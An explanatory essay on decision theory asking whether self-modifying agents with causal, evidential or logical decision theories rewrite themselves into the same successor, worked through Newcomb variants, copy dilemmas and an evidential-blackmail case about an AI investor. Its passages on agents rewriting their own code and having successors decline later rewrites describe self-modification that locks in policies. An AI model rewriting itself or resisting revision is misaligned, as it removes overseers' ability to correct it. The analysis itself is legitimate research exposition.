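# Would agents with different decision theories rewrite themselves into the same one?

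## Decision theories and the choice of a successor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. On the standard account, the agent assigns each possible outcome a probability, which is its degree of belief that the outcome will occur, and a utility, which is a number measuring how much it wants that outcome. It should then take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about which probabilities to use in the average, and so have developed several rival decision theories. These theories mostly recommend the same acts in ordinary life, but they differ in cases where somebody has predicted what the agent will do or where the agent is dealing with a copy of itself.

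An agent that can change how it makes decisions, such as a program with write access to its source code, must decide whether to do so. It can judge alternative rules only by the rule it already follows, and sometimes that rule implies it would do better with a different one. It is not obvious that agents who start with different rules, and rewrite themselves whenever their current rule favours it, would end up with the same rule.

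### Causal and evidential expected utility

What the rival theories share fits in one line. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act a as

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over every possibility w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for some probability of w that depends on a. Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills the placeholder with an ordinary conditional probability: how likely the agent would think w if it learned that it was going to do a. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) fills it with the probability that w would come about if the agent did a. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities depend on the option, and the dependence is causal rather than merely evidential.

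A different notation is easier to calculate with. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write U for utility, D for the agent's decision and Obs for what it has observed:

EDT: choose the d with the highest E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: choose the d with the highest E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(D = d), the agent draws a diagram of what causes what, erases the arrows that lead into its own decision, sets the decision to d, and recalculates the probabilities of only the things that the decision affects. When the agent instead conditions on D = d, it keeps all the arrows, so it treats its decision as evidence about whatever caused the decision and about anything else with the same cause.

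*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that the two formulas give the same number when an act correlates only with things it causes. Choosing between two dishes on a menu normally meets this condition. The standard example in which the formulas give different numbers is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

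### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

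An EDT agent works out how much it would expect to have on learning of each choice:

Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. (The calculation only works if the agent starts with some doubt about what it will do, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.)

A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot alter what the predictor has done. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. The opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. A CDT agent that understands itself also realises that the predictor probably foresaw this, so it sets p at about 0.01. It then expects $11,000 from both boxes and $10,000 from the opaque one alone, and still takes both.

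EDT agents usually leave this game as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do, which many people count against CDT. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the classic reply that the predictor rewards irrational behaviour. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal theorist's position is consistent, and an evidential theorist will not accept that an act with a predictable reward is irrational.

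EDT also faces a standard objection, the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same sums as in Newcomb's problem, so smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Some philosophers have built versions of EDT under which the agent smokes, but under those versions it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

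### The dilemma against a copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a case that doesn't require a predictor, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two deterministic agents that know they are identical. Each must cooperate or defect, without communicating. An agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects.

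The CDT agent treats its copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. The EDT agent treats its own move as conclusive evidence of the copy's move, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. It would also cooperate with a player who is similar enough without being an exact copy. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time, an EDT agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the match rate is above 75%.

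Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family that includes timeless and functional decision theory. An LDT agent still calculates expected utility, but it evaluates each option by supposing that its decision algorithm outputs that option wherever the algorithm is computed, whether in its own hardware, in a copy or in a predictor's model of it.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* condenses this to "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." An LDT agent cooperates with its copy, takes one box from the predictor, and smokes in the lesion problem, because a lesion does not compute anybody's decisions. LDT's weak point is that nobody has a general method for working out what else would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares call a closely related gap perhaps the largest open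 problem for their theory.

### Policies, and choosing before looking

So far the agent has chosen a single act. It could instead choose a policy, which specifies an act for each possible observation. The difference matters when the agent can see something relevant before it acts. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put the million in one of them if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the million there.

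CDT and EDT agents now behave alike. An agent that sees the million is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and its choice is no longer news about the contents, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate expected winnings of about $11,000 for such an agent, against $990,010 for one that had committed itself to leaving the $1,000 behind whenever the million was there. The same arithmetic covers the remaining policies:

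| Policy in the transparent problem | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| One box if the million is there, both if it is not | $990,010 |
| One box in either case | $990,000 |
| Both boxes in either case | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if the million is there, one if it is not | $10,010 |

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made certain observations, and keeps to it afterwards. Here it would choose from the table before looking at the boxes, and would leave the $1,000 behind with the million in plain sight. In the notation above, the agent evaluates policies in place of single decisions and drops the term Obs from the formula. Any of the theories can be updateless in this sense, and MacDermott and colleagues set out what follows:

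| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | one box | one box | cooperate |

The entries for updateless CDT depend on which arrows the causal diagram includes. In their model of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the prediction, so the choice of policy can cause the predictor to fill the box. No arrow runs from one copy's policy to the other's. An agent that adopted its policy after the predictor had left could not assume that the policy affected the prediction, so the timing of the change matters for a self-modifying agent.

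### Installing a successor

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and that the predictor will examine it on Wednesday. If it does nothing, the predictor will find an agent that takes both boxes, and it can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take only the opaque box, this will cause the predictor to find a one-boxer, and it can expect $990,000. By purely causal reasoning, the agent should therefore rewrite itself. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) makes this argument with a predictor that never errs, and adds that the agent might prefer some third algorithm to both its present one and the patched one. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same result for an agent that is about to meet a new copy of itself. If the agent stays with CDT, its payoff will be 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit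 the change and the agent's payoff will be 2.

An agent's successor is the decision procedure it installs to replace its current one. The modification time, t, is when the agent installs it, which is Monday in the example. A prediction is downstream if the rewrite can still causally affect it, as with Wednesday's examination. All other predictions are upstream, including one made the Sunday before.

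The interesting cases assume an agent that cares about what happens and is indifferent to how it reasons. Yudkowsky imagines an exception, a CDT agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money would induce it to think differently. This agent will never rewrite itself, but only because it values its decision procedure itself enormously.

Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that uses it to decide which theory to use counts that same theory among the best. CDT fails this test here. Meacham makes the definition precise using comprehensive strategies, which are functions from every possible decision problem (a set of beliefs, utilities and available acts) to one of the available acts. Relative to the beliefs and utilities from which the agent is judging, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies that describe how its followers behave are among those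 it ranks highest.

No sensible theory would pass from every standpoint. An agent that has seen a coin land heads, but expects to forget this, has good reason to want its later self to bet on heads regardless, and this doesn't count against its decision theory. So Meacham considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the normal way, keep the same utilities, and follow their theory without lapses. Even for these agents, CDT and EDT fail. His example for EDT is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent judging in advance prefers the strategy of taking one box to the strategy it will actually follow.

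Meacham's example for CDT involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals, so that the offers end within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any single one cannot change whether she accepts infinitely many, so causal reasoning favours accepting it. She therefore accepts them all and ends at −9, whereas she would have had 0 if she had refused everything and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred pieces. A CDT agent choosing a strategy beforehand would plan to stop somewhere. No stopping point is best, since one more piece is always slightly better, and Meacham allows such an agent to settle for a strategy close enough to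 the limit.

### The question stated formally

Let o be everything the agent has observed by the modification time t, and let π be any policy that it could install. A causal agent scores each policy by

E[U | do(install π at t), o]

and an evidential agent scores it by

E[U | install π at t, o].

An LDT agent scores π by supposing that its algorithm outputs "install π" wherever anything computes that algorithm. An updateless agent of any kind leaves some or all of o out of the scoring. In each case the successor is a procedure that carries out the policy with the highest score, or a policy that scores near enough to the top if no highest score exists.

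A decision procedure is a fixed point if an agent that uses it and can rewrite itself has no reason to change its behaviour. The agent's behaviour already matches the policy with the winning score. Yudkowsky calls the opposite condition reflective inconsistency, in which an agent wishes it had a different decision algorithm. Whether a procedure is a fixed point depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its decision theory. For example, a CDT agent has no reason to change its behaviour if it is certain that it will only ever choose from menus.

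Being a fixed point also differs slightly from being self-recommending. Meacham observes that both CDT and EDT become self-recommending if one considers only agents who can bind themselves to a strategy in advance, because the binding then counts as part of how such agents behave. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday to act differently on Friday can be following CDT perfectly, but its original procedure is not a fixed point, because the agent had a reason to replace it and did so.

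In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, agents with different decision theories can rewrite themselves to follow the same policy. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent each consider rewriting themselves on Monday, and the predictor is due on Wednesday, both score the four policies as in the table of winnings above and install the one worth $990,010. An updateless agent that had already settled on that policy would have nothing to change, so all three would make the same choices in this problem. The general question is whether agents with different theories that rewrite themselves at the same time t choose the same policy, and whether a single agent would choose the same policy at every t. For example, if the predictor had examined the CDT agent on Sunday, the agent could no longer count on its rewriting to fill the box.

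### The same code or the same behaviour

"The same endpoint" can mean that two agents run the same code, or only that they behave alike. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes one program that calls a subroutine S and another that calls a different subroutine, S′, which always returns the same output as S for the same input, though the two may have nothing in common internally. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, which agree on every sum as long as both work properly.

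Agents with different decision theories can also behave alike in only some situations. A CDT agent might add a single exception to its decision theory, "in Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box". It would then act like an LDT agent in Newcomb's problem but not when playing against a copy of itself. If it never met a copy, an observer who saw only its choices could not tell it from an LDT agent.

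The formal statement compares the agents' policies and does not specify their code. This is usually enough for an agent that cares only about outcomes, since two programs with the same policy normally earn the same payoff. It is not enough when somebody rewards or punishes the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence that monitors an agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. Picking the same box for a different reason would not save her. Someone who treats agents according to the origin of their code would likewise distinguish between successors with identical policies.

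In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the question of self-recommendation by asking which decision rule an agent would adopt for a whole sequence of problems. Meacham made the test precise in 2010 and proposed a rule under which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act. By then, contributors to the online forum LessWrong were already discussing self-modification directly. Dai's post of August 2009 started updateless decision theory, and later that month Yudkowsky claimed in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a CDT agent able to modify itself turns into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT" (timeless decision theory). Soares and Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also worked, then asked which decision theory a CDT agent would choose to adopt at a given time t, and gave an explicit answer.

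## The view that a causal agent's successor keeps the mark of its origin

Soares and Fallenstein base their answer on a longer version of the dilemma against a copy. A CDT agent can rewrite itself at t = 1, and somebody copies it at t = 2. At t = 3 the original and the copy can each rewrite itself. At t = 4 they play each other once for the same payoffs as before.

### Before and after the copying

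At t = 1 there is only one agent, and both players will inherit whatever it installs. If it installs a procedure that cooperates, it causes both of them to cooperate and gets 2. If it leaves CDT in place, both will defect and it gets 1. By causal reasoning, it should rewrite itself. The new procedure must also turn down the second chance to rewrite, since an agent that went back to CDT at t = 3 would defect at t = 4. (The example assumes that the players cannot tell which of them is the original. If they could, a selfish agent at t = 1 would prefer a policy under which the copy cooperates and the original defects, for a payoff of 3.)

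Suppose instead that the agent does nothing at t = 1. At t = 3 it can still install cooperation, and its preferences are the same, but now it declines. Rewriting would change only its own code, so it treats the copy's move as fixed and faces the original dilemma again, expecting 2p from installing cooperation and 2p + 1 from keeping CDT. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent has overlooked the logical fact that two identical programs in identical situations will either both rewrite themselves or neither will.

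The same calculation would be correct for an outsider. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could alter one player after the copying, without changing the other, should make it defect. The CDT agent at t = 3 reasons as if it were that programmer.

The agent's preferences are the same at t = 1 and t = 3, but it can cause fewer things at t = 3. Soares and Fallenstein say that its "optimization target" has drifted, and a CDT agent that foresees the drift will give something up to prevent it. More generally, they find that a CDT agent at time t rewrites itself to do, from then on, whatever a causal calculation made at t ranks best.

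This follows almost directly from the score a causal agent gives each policy, E[U | do(install π at t), o]. A policy covers every later situation, so choosing the highest-scoring one settles all later choices at once. The installed policy can affect the agent's utility both through the acts it leads to and through its effect on anyone who reads or copies the code after t. An agent that still follows CDT when a later choice arrives counts only the effects of the act, because by then the readers have read the code and the copies exist. The successor still acts on the calculation made at t. The derivation assumes that the agent can install any policy without losing utility by doing so, and that other people respond only to the behaviour the code produces.

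It also matters that others can react to the rewriting. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines CDT for an agent that makes a series of choices, and shows that each policy has the same value whether one intervenes on the next act alone or on the whole future policy. A CDT agent therefore gains nothing merely by evaluating its future acts together, and needs to do something that can influence the predictor. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent can sign a contract to commit itself, it knows that it will favour taking both boxes, and it signs only if it can do so before the prediction.

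### Early and late scans in Newcomb's problem

Arbital applies the same reasoning to a predictor who scans the agent. Suppose a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will choose between the boxes at 9am. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

If she scans the agent at 8am, the rewriting affects her prediction, as in the Monday example. Installing one-boxing is again worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for keeping CDT, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the change.

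If the predictor scanned the agent at 6am, nothing the agent installs at 7am can affect her prediction or the probability that the million is in the box. Whatever that probability is, a two-boxing successor is worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing successor. The agent therefore makes sure its successor will take both boxes, and expects about $11,000.

Arbital points out that the predictor is equally well informed in both cases. A predictor who scans at 6am foresees the rewriting at 7am and knows which algorithm the agent will run at 9am. The agent treats the cases differently because its choice at 7am causally affects only one of the two predictions.

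The agent need not know at 7am which kind of scan it will face, since it can install a procedure that takes the time of the scan into account. The table gives the value of three possible successors, as a CDT agent calculates it at 7am:

| Successor installed at 7am | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| LDT | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| One box after a late scan, both boxes after an early one | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

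The last successor does at least as well as the others in each column, so the agent installs it. It doesn't install LDT outright because, by its reckoning, doing so at 7am doesn't cause the box to be full and only loses $1,000. One objection is that an agent that wants money should install LDT anyway, because a predictor who foresaw an LDT successor at 6am would have filled the box. The CDT agent can accept that, over many such games, agents with LDT successors would average about $990,000 in the early-scan case and the others about $11,000, and still refuse to install LDT.

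Treating early scans differently gains the agent only that $1,000. If the agent could choose only between plain CDT and plain LDT, it would install LDT if it thought the chance of a late scan was more than about 0.1%. The agent therefore builds the exact causal successor only if it can easily write a conditional rule.

Some defenders of two-boxing divide the problem in the same way. *The Newcomb Problem*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that taking both boxes is the rational option, but distinguishes the time before the predictor gains his information from the time after. Before he gains it, you can still influence whether he puts the million in the box, so you should commit to taking only that box.

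An agent that follows CDT without rewriting itself will work against its own earlier plans. In Arbital's example, before the predictor arrives, such an agent would pay $100, or even $100,000, to have an assistant stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes the extra $1,000. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the prediction, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. The causal successor doesn't work against its earlier plans in this way, because it still ranks its options as the agent did at 7am.

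Some predictions are made too early for any rewriting to affect them. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent that can bind itself to any strategy at any time will take both boxes, and will almost certainly get only $1,000. Meacham uses this case to test a principle he draws from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. The principle holds that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if only agents who cannot bind themselves suffer it. This can excuse CDT's losses when the prediction is still to come, but not when it was made before the agent's birth.

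Causal decision theorists have a reply to the charge that their agents end up poor. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines Rachel, an agent who takes both boxes. She can wish she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves $1,000,000 and still hold that $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get. Her critics think she could have been the other type. They disagree about whether she chose rationally, but both sides can agree that a causal agent's successor would take both boxes when the agent's rewrite can't causally affect the prediction.

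### Causal dependence and dates

Forum writers call the causal agent's successor "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital, logical decision theorists generally expect that if the agent rewrites itself at 7am, its successor will follow LDT where a correlation arose after 7am and CDT where it arose earlier. Such a successor would cooperate with a clone made after 7am and defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone will also rewrite itself at 7am and arrive at the same procedure.

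The summary is a good approximation, because an act at 7am can affect only later events. But many later events don't depend on that act, and a policy's score counts only what installing it would cause, so going by the date sometimes gives the wrong answer.

A successor can defect even against a twin that did not exist until after the rewriting. In one example, engineers carried a backup of the agent's code years ago to a station near Neptune, about four light-hours from Earth. The agent rewrites itself on Earth at 7am. At 8am the engineers start a twin from the backup, and at 9am the agent and the twin each make one move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No signal that left Earth at 7am can reach Neptune before about 11am, so the agent cannot causally affect the twin's move. At 7am it therefore compares 2p with 2p + 1, as the agent did at t = 3, and installs a policy of defecting against this twin.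 The twin has the same code and reasons the same way, so it also defects and each gets 1.

Now suppose the engineers wait for a broadcast of the agent's new code, use it to start the twin at noon, and then hold the game. Installing cooperation at 7am then causes the twin to cooperate, and the agent prefers getting 2 to getting 1. The twin is no more similar to the agent than in the first version, but the similarity now comes from the rewriting.

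The same issue arises when the predictor is nearby but uses an old copy of the agent. Suppose she copies the agent's code at 6am and never looks at the agent again. At 8am she runs the copy, watches it go through the 7am rewriting and the 9am choice, and fills the box accordingly. The real agent has already rewritten itself by then, but that rewriting had no influence on her prediction, so the successor takes both boxes. If she had instead read the agent's current code at 8am, the successor would have taken one box, although both methods would have given her the same information about its choice.

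Arbital's *Son of CDT* makes the same distinction for a CDT agent that writes a separate new agent. The new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it, but takes both if she examines only the CDT agent and works out what it will build. Soares and Fallenstein likewise hold that a CDT agent, from the moment it exists, regards the behaviour of any instance run from its original source code as causally separate from its own. They consider this a serious weakness because blackmailers who have the original code could exploit it.

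The snapshot case has a possible exception. If the predictor's simulation is detailed enough, an agent at 7am may be unsure whether it is the real agent or the copy running on her computer. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that CDT may recommend one-boxing to an agent with this doubt, if the simulated version cares about the money the real one receives. The same reasoning applies to the choice of a successor. Let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose the simulation is always accurate. Installing one-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it is worthwhile if s is above about 0.1%. The exception doesn't apply to a predictor who analyses the code without running it, or to an agent that is sure it is real.

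A prediction can also depend only slightly on the rewriting. Suppose installing one-boxing would raise the probability that the million is in the box from q₀ to q₁. The agent compares q₁ × $1,000,000 with q₀ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and installs one-boxing if the rise is more than one tenth of a percentage point. For a scan at 8am the rise is 98 points, and for a scan at 6am it is zero. If the predictor relies on her 6am scan but has a one in a hundred chance of scanning again at 8am, the rise is 0.98 points. This is nearly ten times the rise needed, so the agent's successor will take one box if it cannot find out whether she scanned again. If it can find out, it will take both boxes whenever she did not.

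The answer also depends on what the agent counts as its own action. Soares and Fallenstein complain that CDT is underspecified here, because it treats the agent's action as a single point in a causal diagram but gives no rule for placing that point, which is especially awkward if the agent is spread over several machines. For example, two machines running the same code may be about to rewrite themselves. If the diagram treats them as one agent, an intervention changes both, and the agent makes their successors cooperate with each other. If it treats them as two, each takes the other's rewrite as fixed and makes its own successor defect. Two causal agents who rewrite themselves at the same moment could therefore end up with different successors because they drew their diagrams differently.

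Oesterheld is mainly interested in cooperation with similar agents in parts of the universe that we can never reach. He starts with a case that a CDT agent handles well. Tonight somebody will make 19 copies of you, and tomorrow the 20 of you will play a game in which each player either cooperates, giving $2,000 to every other player, or defects, taking $5,000. If all 20 cooperate, each receives $38,000, and if all defect, each receives $5,000. You care only about your own money. A CDT agent would commit to cooperating before the copying, since this causes all the copies to cooperate. It could also adopt the general rule of doing whatever it would have committed to do at time t, instead of making a separate commitment for every such game.

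This rule doesn't cover the distant agents, because nobody copied them from the agent's future self. The causal successor has no reason to cooperate with them, however similar their reasoning. Oesterheld allows for a weaker form of cooperation if the Everett interpretation of quantum physics is correct. On that interpretation the world continually branches, so versions of the agent in branches that separate after the agent commits would presumably inherit the commitment.

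### What the agent has already seen

The successor is updateless about what it observes after t, but it takes for granted whatever the agent knew at t. Arbital discusses a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows the difference. A CDT agent is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take it to town if it promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The agent values its life at $1,000,000, and nobody can enforce the promise. Once in town, the agent would keep its money, and the driver can tell this from its face, so he leaves it behind.

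A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the driver reads its face will install a policy of paying. Its successor will pay when it reaches town, even though it is safe by then and knows that paying gains it nothing more. If the agent can rewrite itself only after reaching town, it already knows that the driver took it there, so it will not install a policy of paying this driver. It may well install one for drivers it has yet to meet.

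### Later rewrites

According to Arbital, the dividing line does not move forward when the successor rewrites itself again. If a causal successor creates more agents, they all inherit what Arbital calls the same "magic moment", and they all check whether a predictor's knowledge of them is causally downstream of the original CDT agent's act of writing code.

This is because the policy chosen at t also covers what to do when offered another rewrite. Suppose the agent that rewrote itself on Monday, and whose predictor examined it on Wednesday, gets a second chance to rewrite itself on Thursday. A CDT agent would regard the prediction as fixed and would arrange to take both boxes on Friday. The successor instead ranks its options by what installing them on Monday would have caused. Installing a policy of switching back on Thursday would have led the predictor to leave the box empty, so the successor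 sticks with taking one box and is therefore a fixed point.

The same holds if the successor builds a new machine on Thursday and sends it to face the boxes. The predictor examined the successor on Wednesday and worked out what kind of machine it would build. Although she made her prediction before the machine existed, the rewriting on Monday influenced that prediction, so the machine takes one box. If she had based her prediction on a scan from Sunday, the machine would take both.

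A CDT agent therefore has reason to rewrite itself as soon as it can, because the rewrite cannot affect any scan or copy made before it. Delay has permanent effects. Suppose that two CDT agents have the same beliefs and preferences, that one rewrites itself on Monday and the other on Thursday, and that a predictor scans both on Wednesday. On Friday the first agent's successor takes one box and the second's takes both. They will both take one box from any predictor who first scans them the following week. But if Wednesday's predictor returns with more boxes filled according to her old scans, they will again choose differently, and neither will see any reason to adopt the other's policy.

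## What evidential agents turn themselves into, and where they part from causal ones

A CDT agent rewrites itself because it will later be able to cause fewer things than it can now. An EDT agent can have reason to rewrite itself because it will later know more. EDT treats a choice as evidence about whatever the agent is still unsure of when it chooses. If the agent expects to see inside a box on Friday before choosing, it can foresee on Monday that its choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. It will choose on that basis, and on Monday it regards that choice as a mistake.

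In the original version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent turns down the binding contract that a CDT agent would sign before the prediction, because it is going to take one box anyway. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that the EDT agent runs into difficulty when it can look into the opaque box before choosing. It would take both boxes once it had looked, so it avoids looking.

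Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the boxes' contents unless the agent pays them $1. The EDT agent pays, and with the usual 99% accurate predictor it would pay up to $979,000. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the agent would rather keep its dollar and commit its later self to taking one box no matter what it sees. An agent that can rewrite itself can do this.

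### How an EDT agent scores its successors

Forum writers call the evidential successor "son-of-EDT". To compare it with the causal successor, let K be a full description of everything that the rewriting cannot affect, and let V(π, K) be the utility that the agent expects from policy π if K is true. Isaacs and Levinstein give formulas for single acts, which carry over to policies as follows:

evidential score of π = Σ Pr(K | install π at t, o) × V(π, K)

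causal score of π = Σ Pr(K | o) × V(π, K)

The sums run over every possible K, and o is again everything the agent has observed by t. Only the first factor differs: the EDT agent uses the probability it would assign to K if it learned that it was going to install π, while the CDT agent uses its current probability for K. The scores can therefore differ only if installing a policy would be evidence about something the agent cannot affect. If o already settles K, no policy can provide further evidence about it, and the two agents give each policy the same score.

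Neither formula includes what the agent will observe after t, so the evidential successor is updateless in the same way as the causal one. The agent can install such a policy without abandoning EDT, because EDT recommends installing it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends EDT agents that update on evidence about who and where they are, and it likewise allows them to commit to later acts they would not otherwise endorse.

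### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal agents both install the policy worth $990,010 if they can rewrite themselves on Monday and the predictor comes on Wednesday. Suppose instead that they first get the chance on Thursday, after the predictor has left but before they have seen the boxes.

On Thursday the EDT agent does the same as on Monday, because a good predictor will have foreseen the rewriting and the expected winnings are unchanged. The CDT agent treats the contents as fixed and makes sure that its successor will take both boxes. If the chance to rewrite comes only on Friday, when the million is already visible, neither agent wants to change.

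On Thursday the EDT agent relies on the predictor having foreseen the rewriting. If she scanned the agent on Sunday without knowing that it could rewrite itself, its choice on Thursday may be only weak evidence of what she predicted. Even so, as before, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of the million is enough for the EDT agent to rewrite itself. A CDT agent would count only the part of the rise that its rewriting caused.

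### Bets on ten baseball games

Seeing the boxes stops an agent's choice from being evidence about them, but other kinds of information turn a choice into evidence. Meacham discusses an example by Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent bets on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

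A CDT agent ignores the announcements because its bets have no effect on the games. A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70, so the agent always bets on the Yankees and expects to finish $7 ahead.

An EDT agent that hears it will win its bet can win $2 on the Red Sox or $1 on the Yankees, so it bets on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it can lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees, so it still bets on the Red Sox. Over ten bets, it expects to win one and finish $7 behind. The announcement alone doesn't reveal who will win the game, but the announcement and the bet together do, so an EDT agent that has heard the announcement treats its bet as evidence about the game.

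Before the series starts, the agent can foresee this. It compares two policies, always betting on the Yankees and always betting on the Red Sox. The example excludes bettors who switch teams according to the announcement, because the predictor would sometimes have nothing true to announce to them. At this stage, neither policy is evidence about the games, so the agent values the Yankees policy at $7 and the Red Sox policy at −$7, and installs the Yankees policy. Its successor then bets as an unmodified CDT agent would.

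If the EDT agent can rewrite itself only after hearing the announcement for the first game, it will back the Red Sox in that game, because it chooses its successor already knowing that announcement. It will back the Yankees in the other nine. Judged from before the series, this is worth −$0.70 + 9 × $0.70 = $5.60.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem with the same structure and much higher stakes. An AI agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. He also has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if either there is no scandal and he predicts the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts it will refuse. In the message,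 he explains all this and asks for the money.

An EDT agent that receives the message pays. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an agent known to pay will nearly always get the message. The losses under each policy are:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
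|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | message arrives, $100 million | no message, $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | no message, nothing | message arrives, $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent that has not yet received a message would give up to $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses to pay. This holds even if the researcher has already sent the message but the agent hasn't read it, provided that he took the coming rewrite into account. After reading the message, the agent doesn't want to change, and it pays. A CDT agent refuses at every stage, so it has nothing to rewrite in this problem.

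The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT agents with enough self-knowledge will usually avoid acting merely to get good news. Soares and Fallenstein say his defence doesn't cover their case, because the agent may understand its own mind perfectly and still not know whether there is a scandal.

Isaacs and Levinstein have an example in which the EDT agent tampers with its own information. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. When he sees red he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. They wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will always respond to red in the same way. If he sees red and doesn't pay, he is 90% confident of torture. If he pays, the red light may be the rigged one, so he is less confident, and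 EDT tells him to pay. (This depends on a disputed view of how to update on evidence about where one is in time, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge.)

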